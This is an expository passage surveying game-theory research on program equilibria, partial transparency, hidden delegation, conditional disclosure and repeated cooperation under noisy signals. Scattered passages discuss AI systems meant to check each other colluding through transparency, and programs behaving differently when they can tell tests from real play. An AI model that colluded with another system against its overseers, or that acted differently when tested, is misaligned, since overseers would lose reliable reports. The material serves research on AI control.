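The errors also give players a reason to change programs. Someone who always cooperates against this program earns about 4.95, while someone who submits a copy of it earns about 4.45, because the copy sometimes reacts to a defection that never happened. Without errors, both choices earn exactly 5, so even the slightest error breaks the tie, as in Bagwell's theorem. But once one player always cooperates, the other does best to defect.

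A more forgiving program can restore the equilibrium. If it defects only about 21 percent of the time after simulating a defection, the other player earns the same on average whatever program they submit. Two copies then cooperate about 99.7 percent of the time, although neither player would earn less by switching to another program.

Oesterheld's program may never stop running when there are more than two players. If each program simulates two others 95 percent of the time, for example, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random depth, then run the others with inputs that make them draw smaller depths. They prove that simulation achieves essentially everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem when all the programs can use the same sequence of random numbers, but it does not when they can't.

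In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one or two defect, each defector gets 14 and anyone else gets nothing. Two pirates can stop a defector by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one pirate hiring a lawyer isn't enough.

Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. With shared random numbers, the other two programs can almost always hire lawyers exactly when it defects, so the defector earns about 9.25 on average. Without shared numbers, each of the other programs simulates a separate random draw. Often only one or neither hires a lawyer, and the defector can earn 10.75. Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs relying only on simulation can sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers, even though every program has access to the others' complete code. The problem doesn't arise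 in games such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff.

### Turning code into a belief

All these programs receive the opponent's full code. Duclaux and colleagues replace the code with a belief. Players choose from a fixed library of programs, and a transparency map τ assigns each program π a belief τ(π), a probability distribution over the library. When a player submits π, the opponent's program receives τ(π). If τ(π) gives π a probability of 1, the opponent knows the program exactly. If τ assigns the same belief to every program, the opponent learns nothing about which program was submitted.

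In this model, the same program always produces the same belief, so there is no random error. The belief also doesn't depend on what the players expect each other to submit. A follower in Bagwell's game ignores a bad signal because it is already certain of the leader's action, but a program in this model can base its action only on the belief.

The version of DupocBot for this setting adds up the probabilities of all the programs it can prove would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. Unlike the original, it can be exploited. At α = 0.8, it may cooperate when programs that would defect have a total probability of 20 percent, and the real opponent may be one of them.

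### Deviations that nobody can see

Partial transparency is no help if players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive and every action *x*, the library contains a program ρ that

- gives the opponent the same belief as π does, so that τ(ρ) = τ(π), and
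- plays *x* when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are provably exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

1. Let μ be the belief that player 1's program receives, and let *x* be player 1's best response to *a*₂ in the original game.
2. By assumption, player 1 could submit a program ρ that looks the same to player 2 and plays *x* after μ.
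3. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play *a*₂.
4. Player 2's program hasn't changed, so player 1's program would still receive μ, and ρ would play *x*.
5. Player 1 could therefore get the payoff from *x* against *a*₂. Since player 1 can't gain by changing programs in equilibrium, *a*₁ must already be a best response to *a*₂.

The same argument applies to player 2, so *a*₁ and *a*₂ form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, for any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, each player can submit a program that always plays their equilibrium action. Neither can influence the other's action by switching programs, so neither can gain.

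In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if even one player can deviate undetectably, both players defect in every pure equilibrium. By the proof, the player who can deviate undetectably defects. The other player would then get 0 by cooperating but can guarantee at least 1 by always defecting, so that player defects too.

If an observer sees only how a program responds to certain test inputs, the program's owner can change how it responds to all other inputs without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

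### How much transparency cooperation needed

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency a particular library of eight programs needs to cooperate. One program always cooperates, one always defects, two are DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four simulate how the opponent would treat simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. Players earn 2 each from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator gets −1.

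With full transparency, the game has fully cooperative equilibria, and in each of them both players use DupocBot at least one ninth of the time. In simulations where more successful programs spread, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation.

Under partial transparency, the belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the one the opponent submitted. Behavioural signals measure resemblance by counting the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently, while syntactic signals compare the structure of their code. The transparency level *t* is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

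| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Syntactic signals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 results in mutual defection. Raising *t* by just 0.01 makes full cooperation possible in equilibrium, and all the simulated populations then end up cooperating fully. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they keep cycling and cooperate about 20 percent of the time.

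At α = 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain that the other program is one it is written to cooperate with. Below full transparency, every belief gives some probability to all eight programs, including the one that always defects. Only the program that always cooperates is written to cooperate with all eight, so the other seven always defect.

The two types of signal have different thresholds even though *t* measures the same share of uncertainty in both. Cautious programs need less transparency with behavioural signals than with syntactic ones, and the reverse is true of less cautious programs. The threshold therefore depends on which programs a signal confuses with each other, as well as on how much the signal reveals overall.

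### How far the thresholds depend on the library

Duclaux and colleagues tested other program libraries only under full transparency. Removing CupodBot changed little. Adding two programs that each defect against only one particular opponent reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 percent, and adding two more proof-based programs brought it back to 100 percent. This suggests that cooperation under full transparency doesn't depend on one favorable selection of programs.

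There is no such check for the thresholds. Adding a program would change both the behavioural distances and the uncertainty that *t* measures, so a figure such as 0.14 applies only to these eight programs.

The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. The experiment measures how much transparency programs need if they add up probabilities and compare the total with α. At every transparency level above zero, the opponent's actual program has the highest probability in the belief. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore always identify its opponent correctly, and could cooperate with its copies even at *t* = 0.01. The theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't explain the thresholds, because no two of the eight programs produce the same belief once *t* is above zero.

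This matters because Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that are supposed to check each other but might collude, so here cooperation is the outcome to prevent. Keeping transparency below a threshold from this experiment would not stop programs that made better use of their beliefs from colluding.

DupocBot's encounters with two of the simulating programs depend on an open question about the length of certain proofs, and the table assumes one answer. If the other answer is correct, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

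### A single number for the difference

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reduces the information much further. Each program sees only one number, which measures how different the two programs are and may contain random errors.

In the main example, each player chooses a threshold θ for their program. Each program sees the difference between the two thresholds plus its own random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its θ. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

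Suppose player 2 keeps a threshold of 1 and player 1 lowers theirs by Δ, where Δ is at most one half. Player 2's program sees Δ plus the error, and cooperates with probability 1 − Δ. Player 1's program sees the same increase but also has a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2Δ. With the usual payoffs, player 1 gains 2Δ by defecting more often and loses 5Δ because player 2 also defects more often. The table gives the results.

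| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 4.70 | 4.10 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help player 1 either, because it also makes the programs more different. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, as it would be in any version of this game where cooperating gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. But any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. With thresholds of 0.3, for example, each program cooperates only 30 percent of the time. If both thresholds are zero or lower, both players always defect.

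In this example, the result depends on the shape of the noise but not on its amount. If the errors range from 0 to 10, the players can choose thresholds of 10 and get the same result. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they have no upper limit, so the players can't cooperate all the time in equilibrium. With the usual payoffs they can come close, because a shared threshold two standard deviations above the average error is an equilibrium in which each program cooperates about 98 percent of the time. If cooperating gave the other player 2 points instead of 5, no threshold above the average error would be stable, so each program would cooperate at most half the time.

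Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who can try to fake a difference of zero. Suppose the errors again range from 0 to 1, both players have a threshold of 1, and an attempt at faking works with probability *m*. A player who switches to always defecting gets 6 if the faking works and 1 if it fails, or 1 + 5*m* on average. This is no better than cooperating if *m* is at most 80 percent. So the signal must expose a defector at least 20 percent of the time, the same rate that Block and Levine's code of conduct requires when there are no false alarms.

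### Choosing the measure of difference

The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues covers the same kind of outcomes as Tennenholtz's. Any combination of strategies that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference. The measure needs only two values. It can be 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, with each agreed program punishing when the value is 1.

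This shows that a single bit can replace the whole code, but only if the bit is chosen well. The measure in the proof serves the same purpose as CliqueBot's comparison, and whoever supplies it must already know which programs the players should submit. At the other extreme, a constant measure leaves only the equilibria of the original game.

A specially designed measure of how much two programs differ can also support lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that more natural measures rule this out in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. Such a measure must treat the players alike, give its lowest values to exact copies, and reveal little about what a program does when the difference is large. Under these conditions, if an equilibrium is at least as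 good for both players as every other equilibrium and better for at least one, it gives both the same payoff. Full access to code does not narrow the choice of equilibrium in this way.

### What trained networks did

Oesterheld and colleagues trained small neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether programs could learn this kind of cooperation. Cooperating and defecting each meant imitating a complicated mathematical function, and networks could also do something in between. Each network's payoff was −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Each network received a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed on a set of sample inputs.

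The researchers trained the two networks in turns, each time improving one network's response to the other. All 26 runs started from random networks and ended at or near mutual defection. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents if the other network doesn't respond to similarity, so neither learns to do so.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against exact copies of itself and against random networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. The researchers then trained the networks against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but quickly lost some of that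 cooperation once they began training against each other.

These results show that networks can keep some similarity-based cooperation while each is learning to exploit the other. But the networks needed initial training designed for this purpose, and the researchers gave them a direct measure of how similarly they behaved. Two real AI systems might know only that they were trained in similar ways. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that this could be enough for cooperation, but did not test it.

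### What the signal has to reveal

In both models, a signal supports cooperation only if it tends to change when a player switches to a program that defects. How much of the code the signal reveals matters much less. Suppose an observer can read 999 of a program's 1,000 lines, but the last line can override all the others. For every program, there is another that looks identical to the observer but takes the opposite action. By the theorem on undetectable deviations, only the equilibria of the original game remain. The threshold programs see none of each other's code and can still cooperate fully, because any player who lowers their threshold to defect more often also increases the difference that the opponent sees.

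Tags fail to support cooperation for the same reason as the 999 lines. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which each program carries a visible tag that its owner chooses freely. A defecting program can carry the same tag as a cooperating one, so a rule such as "cooperate with programs that have my tag" can be exploited, even though it can resemble similarity-based cooperation. With two players, both defect in every equilibrium.

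## When players control what the other side sees

In the models so far, the rules of the game fix how much each player can see, or how much payoff a player must give up to look. In practice, players can often influence what the other side sees. A negotiator can send a lawyer with confidential instructions, and a government can admit foreign inspectors or turn them away.

### Delegates with hidden instructions

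Someone who can't credibly promise to be tough can hire a delegate who earns more by being tough. If the other side can read the contract, this works as a commitment. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, study the case where the other side knows it is facing a delegate but can't see the contract. In their example, a proposer makes a low or a high offer, which a responder accepts or rejects. The payoffs are in dollars, with the proposer's first.

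| | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Low offer** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **High offer** | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A responder who decides in person accepts even the low offer, because $1 is better than nothing. The proposer therefore offers low and gets $5. Suppose the responder can instead hire a delegate for a total of $1. A tough contract pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one, the proposer offers high, and the responder keeps $4 after paying for the delegate.

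If the contract is hidden, the proposer has to guess whether the delegate is weak or tough. A low offer earns the proposer $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, whereas a high offer earns $1 from either. The proposer therefore prefers the low offer if the chance that the delegate is weak is above 20 percent. This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer would assume that any delegate is probably weak, so the responder saves the cost of hiring one and decides in person. In the other, the responder hires a delegate who is tough at least 80 percent of the time, and the proposer makes the high offer.

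Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts don't change which outcomes are Nash equilibria. The high offer is consistent with this, since even without a delegate there is a Nash equilibrium in which the responder plans to reject a low offer and the proposer offers high. But without a delegate the threat isn't credible, because a responder who received a low offer would take the dollar. A tough delegate would reject the low offer, so a hidden contract can make the threat credible. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) reports that earlier work had shown that hidden contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of a game with successive moves, provided that nobody can renegotiate them.

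They can't do the same for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If the other side cooperates because it expects a generous delegate, the principal, who hires the delegate, can earn 6 instead of 5 by secretly ordering the delegate to defect. Undetectable deviations of this kind also prevent cooperation between programs.

Katz's result assumes everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing people, such as getting them to work hard, and that principal and delegate value income and effort in the same way. He expected these conditions to fail in most cases. When they do, a contract written only to motivate the delegate or share risk can also commit the delegate. For example, a firm may have to pay its sales staff a commission on revenue to keep them working, which also gives them a reason to undercut rivals. A rival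 who knows the firm has to pay this way can predict the price cuts without seeing a contract.

### What a proposer makes of a delegate

The equilibrium with a tough delegate is vulnerable to mistakes by proposers. Both kinds of delegate accept a high offer, but after a low offer the weak delegate earns the responder $1 and the tough one earns nothing. A hidden tough contract therefore never earns the responder more than a hidden weak one. If proposers sometimes offer low by mistake, the responder earns more by secretly writing a weak contract.

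In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found that the benefit of hidden delegation depends partly on how likely the other side is to observe it, whether the game is repeated, and whether the principal gives the delegate an incentive or a direct instruction. Suppose the proposer in the bargaining example makes an unintended low offer one time in a hundred. A tough contract then costs the responder about one cent on average, but a proposer who reads a weak contract will offer low, which costs the responder about $4. The tough contract is therefore better if the proposer reads it more than about 0.25% of the time.

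Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer should expect a tough delegate in any case. A responder willing to accept a low offer could do so in person and save the dollar, so paying for a delegate suggests some other purpose. Koçkesen and Ok therefore require that, in equilibrium, a player who sees an unexpected move look for an equilibrium in which that move makes sense before treating it as a mistake. They prove that, under this requirement, a principal always delegates if the cost is low enough and the original game has a Nash equilibrium that gives the principal more than playing in person would and in which the other side responds sensibly at every point.

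They consider this reasoning plausible because people seldom hire someone by accident, but laboratory evidence suggests otherwise. In *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy 2001), people played a simple bargaining game of this type, and responders who used a delegate under hidden terms received a smaller share. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. When proposers used delegates, their share rose, even though the delegate did not commit them to anything. So a principal who relies on others to infer toughness may pay for a delegate and then get a worse offer.

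Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the proposer can at least tell whether there is a delegate. In an experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could let a third party divide the money, but responders could not check whether they had. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed that someone else had made it.

### When the parties can revise the contract in secret

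To deter low offers, a tough contract must also be hard to renegotiate. Suppose the proposer offers low anyway. The responder can then promise the delegate the usual fee plus ten cents for accepting. The delegate is better off, and the responder collects $1 instead of nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer low however tough the original contract was. Koçkesen and Ok rule out such revisions by assumption and limit their conclusion to cases in which renegotiation is costly or restricted.

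Some commitment can survive renegotiation if a player has private information. *Commitment without reputation* analyses games in which the second mover hires a delegate, and it identifies the strategies that the two would have no reason to renegotiate. If the contract is visible, the second mover gets the best payoff that any such strategy allows. If it is hidden, contracts can support any equilibrium of the original game in which the second mover uses such a strategy. Visibility therefore still helps the second mover, because a hidden contract allows the best of these outcomes but does not guarantee it.

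In *Credible Delegation*, Corts and Neher (2006) found another exception, for a firm (the principal) that delegates decisions to other firms (its agents). Hidden or renegotiable contracts can commit the principal if and only if it uses several separately owned agents. Each agent knows that the principal might renegotiate with the others, which limits the contracts the agent will accept.

### Revealing a secret only to someone who can't exploit it

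A delegate's contract hides what a player will do. Players also have private information about themselves, which they may want to share with one counterpart but not another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2 is strong or weak, and country 2 either accepts it or fights.

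Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins a war 80 percent of the time if it is strong and 40 percent of the time if it is weak, so fighting is worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. Country 1 believes there is a 25 percent chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.3, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of 0.55. If it offers 0.7, both types accept, but country 1 keeps only 0.3. Country 1 therefore offers 0.3 and risks war.

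The war is wasteful, because if country 1 knew its opponent was strong, the two could agree on a split of 0.2 and 0.8, and each would get 0.1 more than by fighting. In many settings, players reveal such facts whenever they can prove them, a result known as unravelling. The strongest players reveal their strength, so others start to take silence as a sign of weakness, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal theirs too.

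But in this example country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will learn which. Attacking the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.3. Attacking the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.2, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. If a strong country 2 admits inspectors, it can expect an attack, which would leave it with 0.5 even if it received a share of 0.8. It prefers war, which is worth 0.7.

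DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that makes both a player's actions and its disclosures depend on the other player's device. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1's device offers 0.8 to a strong opponent, offers 0.3 to a weak one, and never attacks the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and fights. Country 1's average payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.575, a strong country 2 gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a weak one still gets 0.3.

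Their folk theorem extends this to games with any number of players. It states that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The second condition means that each player, whatever their private information, gets at least as much as they could if all the others punished them while keeping their own secrets. The theorem needs several things:

- The devices must be able to recognise one another, and must bind what a player discloses as well as what they do.
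- Disclosures must be verifiable, so a player can withhold a fact but can't fake one.
- The players need a source of randomness that they all trust, so that they can coordinate their actions.

Verification matters because a weak country 2 would gain 0.5 by pretending to be strong. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, players couldn't prove their private information, so an outcome could be an equilibrium only if nobody had a reason to lie. The timing of disclosure also matters, because if a device revealed its owner's secrets before checking the other device, the owner would have to punish an opponent who already knew the weak point.

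The theorem also assumes that devices never misread each other, but the deal in the example can hold even with many errors. Suppose country 1 submits a device that takes the agreed deal and then attacks. Country 1 earns 0.675 if country 2's device fails to detect this, and an average of 0.4 from war if it succeeds. If there are no false alarms, country 1 gains nothing from this as long as country 2's device detects it at least about 36 percent of the time.

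### Showing the strategy and hiding the secret

Like CliqueBot, the devices in the folk theorem recognise only exact copies of the expected devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a more flexible version from Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent but occasionally cooperates without running the simulation. Their program discloses and cooperates if it finds in simulation that the others do the same. If it skips the full check one percent of the time, a player who switches to another program can gain at most about two percent of the highest payoff in the game. As in the loan example, the programs must not be able to tell a simulation from the real interaction.

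A player who shares code may also reveal the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing this information separately from the strategy, so that a player can show the strategy alone. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other in full and report only what their devices have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

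*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept much of this. They doubt that neural networks trained by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated, and they present the theorem as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

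### Refusing to look

Country 2 benefits from hiding its weak point because country 1 would exploit it. A player can also benefit from not seeing what the other side has done. In Poulsen and Roos's bargaining experiment, player A demands a share of 100 points, and then player B demands a share. If the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing. If B sees that A has demanded 99, the best B can do is ask for 1, so A can take nearly everything. A can't force B to give way if A knows that B won't look. Any two demands that add up to 100 are then an equilibrium, and Poulsen and Roos expected players to settle on 50 each.

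Refusing to look helps B only if A knows about it, because a secret refusal can't change A's demand and B might as well look. Participants in Copenhagen played 15 rounds. When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40 percent of B players at first refused to look, but more than 85 percent refused by the end. When A couldn't see the decision, only 18 percent refused on average, with no significant trend, so players didn't need practice to see that useful information was worth having.

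In a later experiment, *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), pairs of participants knew they would play one of two games. Each could find out for free which game it was, and the other player learned whether they had. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their choices broadly matched what theory predicts for rational players.

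Whether looking helps depends on how the player would respond to what they see. Player B would give in after seeing a large demand, so B does better not to look. In the loan example, Alice would walk out if she saw a dishonest program, so she would lose the deal by refusing to look.

A player can also choose to see only part of what the other side sends. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) examines simple games in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver with two possible actions. It proves that a receiver who chooses in advance how much of the message to see can do as well as one who can commit to a response. Seeing less of the message keeps the receiver from distinguishing cases she would otherwise treat differently, so the response she would have liked to promise can become her best one.

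### The case against more visibility

More visible commitments don't necessarily make both sides better off. In the bargaining example with a delegate, a readable contract leaves the responder $3 richer and the proposer $4 poorer, and the remaining dollar pays for the delegate. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested credible commitments of this type in the laboratory and found that responders used them to exploit proposers, though less than theory predicts.

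Visibility can also help two players at the expense of a third. Duclaux and colleagues worry that this could happen with AI systems that are supposed to check each other. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Greater transparency, which generally helped programs cooperate in the paper's experiments, would then help these systems collude.

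One reply is that a designer can control what each program sees of the other, which is how Duclaux and colleagues treat the problem. Their theorem on undetectable deviations implies that the designer need not hide everything. If the programs interact only once, the designer need only ensure that each could switch from staying silent to reporting without changing what the other sees. The programs could still exchange much other information, such as the work they are supposed to check. But Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether revealing less always reduces cooperation, so a designer can't assume that every reduction in transparency will help.

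Players may also do well when they choose for themselves what to disclose. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) discusses people buying insurance who can prove facts about their own risk. Under the paper's assumptions, voluntary disclosure has equilibria that come as close as one likes to any pair of payoffs that a designer of the information could achieve. An applicant can therefore do almost as well as if she could commit in advance to what she would reveal, rather than being forced to reveal everything because insurers hold silence against her. But the same game can have other equilibria that are worse for her. The result also gives an overseer little reassurance, because two systems that want to collude will choose to reveal whatever helps them do so.

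Partial commitments can also hurt the leader. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a leader who can commit only to staying within certain sets of actions. If these sets are non-overlapping ranges that together cover every possible action, such as producing fewer than 50 units or at least 50, the leader earns at least the lowest payoff from simultaneous play and at most the Stackelberg payoff. With other collections of sets, the leader can earn less than if it could not commit at all.

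## Repeated cooperation when defections are seen with error

Contracts, devices and submitted programs bind the people who use them. Two players who meet repeatedly can stay free to defect and still prefer to cooperate, because if one defects today, the other may stop cooperating tomorrow. (A long-lived player who faces a series of new opponents has to rely on reputation instead.) The two players don't need to commit to punishing defection either, since mutual defection is already an equilibrium of a single round. But punishment has to depend on what the players see, so they sometimes punish each other when neither has defected.

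### Permanent punishment

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs (5 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection). They can't see each other's actions, but after each round both see the same signal, which is bad with probability p if both cooperated and q if one defected. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. Average payoffs discount later rounds in the same way, so a player who gets 5 points in every round averages 5.

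Both players cooperate until the first bad signal and defect forever after it. Their average payoff V combines the current round, with weight 1 − δ, and the future, with weight δ:

V = 5(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − p)V + p], so V = 1 + 4(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp).

A player who defects gains one point now, but raises the probability of a bad signal by q − p, and a bad signal reduces the future average from V to 1. Defecting doesn't pay if

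δ(q − p)(V − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Substituting the formula for V gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 4q − 5p).

Cooperating this way requires a δ of at least 0.2 with a perfect signal, and at least about 0.36 with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. Very patient players can do it whenever q is more than 1.25p, which is 0.0625 if p is 0.05. Block and Levine's code of conduct needed a q of 0.24 in a single round.

But false alarms make this cooperation temporary. The table gives the average payoff for p = 0.05 and q = 0.5.

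| Discount factor δ | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 4.89 | 4.81 | 3.76 | 1.67 |

The first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average, and both players defect in every round after it. More patient players give those later rounds more weight, so their average payoff is lower.

### Measured punishment

Players can do better by punishing less. At δ = 0.9, if they respond to a bad signal with one round of mutual defection and then start cooperating again, their average payoff rises from 3.76 to 4.83. The punishment lowers each player's payoff by about 3.4 points in present value, and defecting makes punishment 45 percentage points more likely, so a defector gains one point but loses about 1.5 on average. Because that loss is larger than needed to deter defection, the players can use a public lottery to punish only about 63 percent of bad signals, which raises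 their average payoff to 4.89 without making defection worthwhile.

To see that this is the limit, let X be the future loss, in today's points, that a bad signal brings each player. Deterrence requires (q − p)X ≥ 1, so X must be at least 1/(q − p). Players who always cooperate still see a bad signal with probability p, which costs them pX per round. Their average payoff is therefore at most

5 − p/(q − p),

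or about 4.89. This limit applies to pure-strategy equilibria that treat both players alike after every signal. Patience doesn't raise it, because δ doesn't appear in the formula. In these equilibria, the players know that every bad signal is a false alarm, but if they stopped punishing the innocent, they would also stop deterring defection.

Delaying information can reduce the loss from punishment. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish between greater patience, more frequent moves and faster reporting, which are equivalent when monitoring is perfect. Suppose our players see their signals only after every second round, and punish only if both signals are bad. This happens 0.25 percent of the time if they cooperate and 2.5 percent of the time if one of them defects once. The required punishment is larger, about 44 points, but it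 is so much rarer that it reduces their payoffs by an average of 0.11 points per pair of rounds instead of 0.11 per round. The average payoff rises to about 4.94, provided δ is at least about 0.925. This scheme would fail if the players saw the first signal immediately, because after a good signal they could both defect in the second round without risking punishment.

### Price wars without cheating

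Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, applied this reasoning to cartels. Several firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, and the price also depends on random changes in demand. When the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms switch to their higher Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

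A firm that slightly exceeds its quota earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, these two effects exactly balance, so no firm ever cheats and weak demand causes every price war. Green and Porter argued that price wars could be part of successful collusion, though economists had often taken them as evidence that attempts to collude were failing. They also argued that regulators shouldn't treat price wars as proof of competition. In normal times, firms in the most profitable arrangement produce a different amount than a monopolist would, giving up some profit to make price wars shorter or less frequent.

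The firms know that a low price reflects weak demand and not cheating, yet they still respond to it. Each firm cares about what the others will do next, and since they all see the same low price and expect one another to raise output, each does best to raise its own. In Bagwell's game, a follower with the same certainty ignored the signal because it cared only about what the leader had already done.

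### Punishing one player instead of both

In Green and Porter's model, a low market price doesn't show which firm produced too much, so the firms have to punish everyone. If signals help identify the defector, the players can shift future payoffs from the suspect to the other player instead of lowering both players' payoffs.

Suppose each player's action in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces its own public signal, and both players expect an average payoff of 4.9. After a bad signal about player 1, they could switch to a plan in which player 2 occasionally defects while player 1 cooperates, lowering player 1's average to 4.8 and raising player 2's to 5.0. A false alarm still hurts a player who cooperated, but it benefits the other player. As players become more patient, smaller shifts are enough to deter defection, and both averages can approach 5.

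*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs above their minimax payoffs. The central condition is that there are action profiles at which one player's deviation never produces the same distribution of public signals as another's. In the game with a single signal, mutual cooperation is not such a profile, because a bad signal has probability q whichever player defects.

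Their theorem takes the signals as given and lets patience grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, asked how much patience a given signal requires. They proved that, in any Nash equilibrium, a player's gain from a deviation is at most

√[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals, and the variance is of the player's payoff over the course of play. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. If separate signals of the two actions are each right 60 percent of the time, players can average 0.9 only if δ is at least about 0.92. If the signals are right 55 percent of the time, δ must be at least about 0.98. Halving a weak signal's advantage over a coin toss thus cuts the largest permissible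 discount rate, 1 − δ, to about a quarter of its previous value. These are necessary conditions, so cooperation may require even more patience. They hold for both public and private signals because the proof gives all the signals to a neutral mediator who advises the players.

### When each player sees a different signal

When signals are private, the players no longer share an event that triggers punishment. Suppose each player privately sees a signal of the other's action, which is bad with probability p if the other cooperated and q if the other defected. Both again plan to defect forever after a bad signal. If player 1 sees one after the first round, she knows it is a false alarm, because player 2 was certain to cooperate. She also believes there is a 95 percent chance that player 2 saw a good signal and will cooperate again. If cooperating was clearly worthwhile in the first round, it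 is still worthwhile now, so she ignores the signal. But if both players ignore bad signals, neither has a reason to cooperate, and commitment fails as it does in Bagwell's game.

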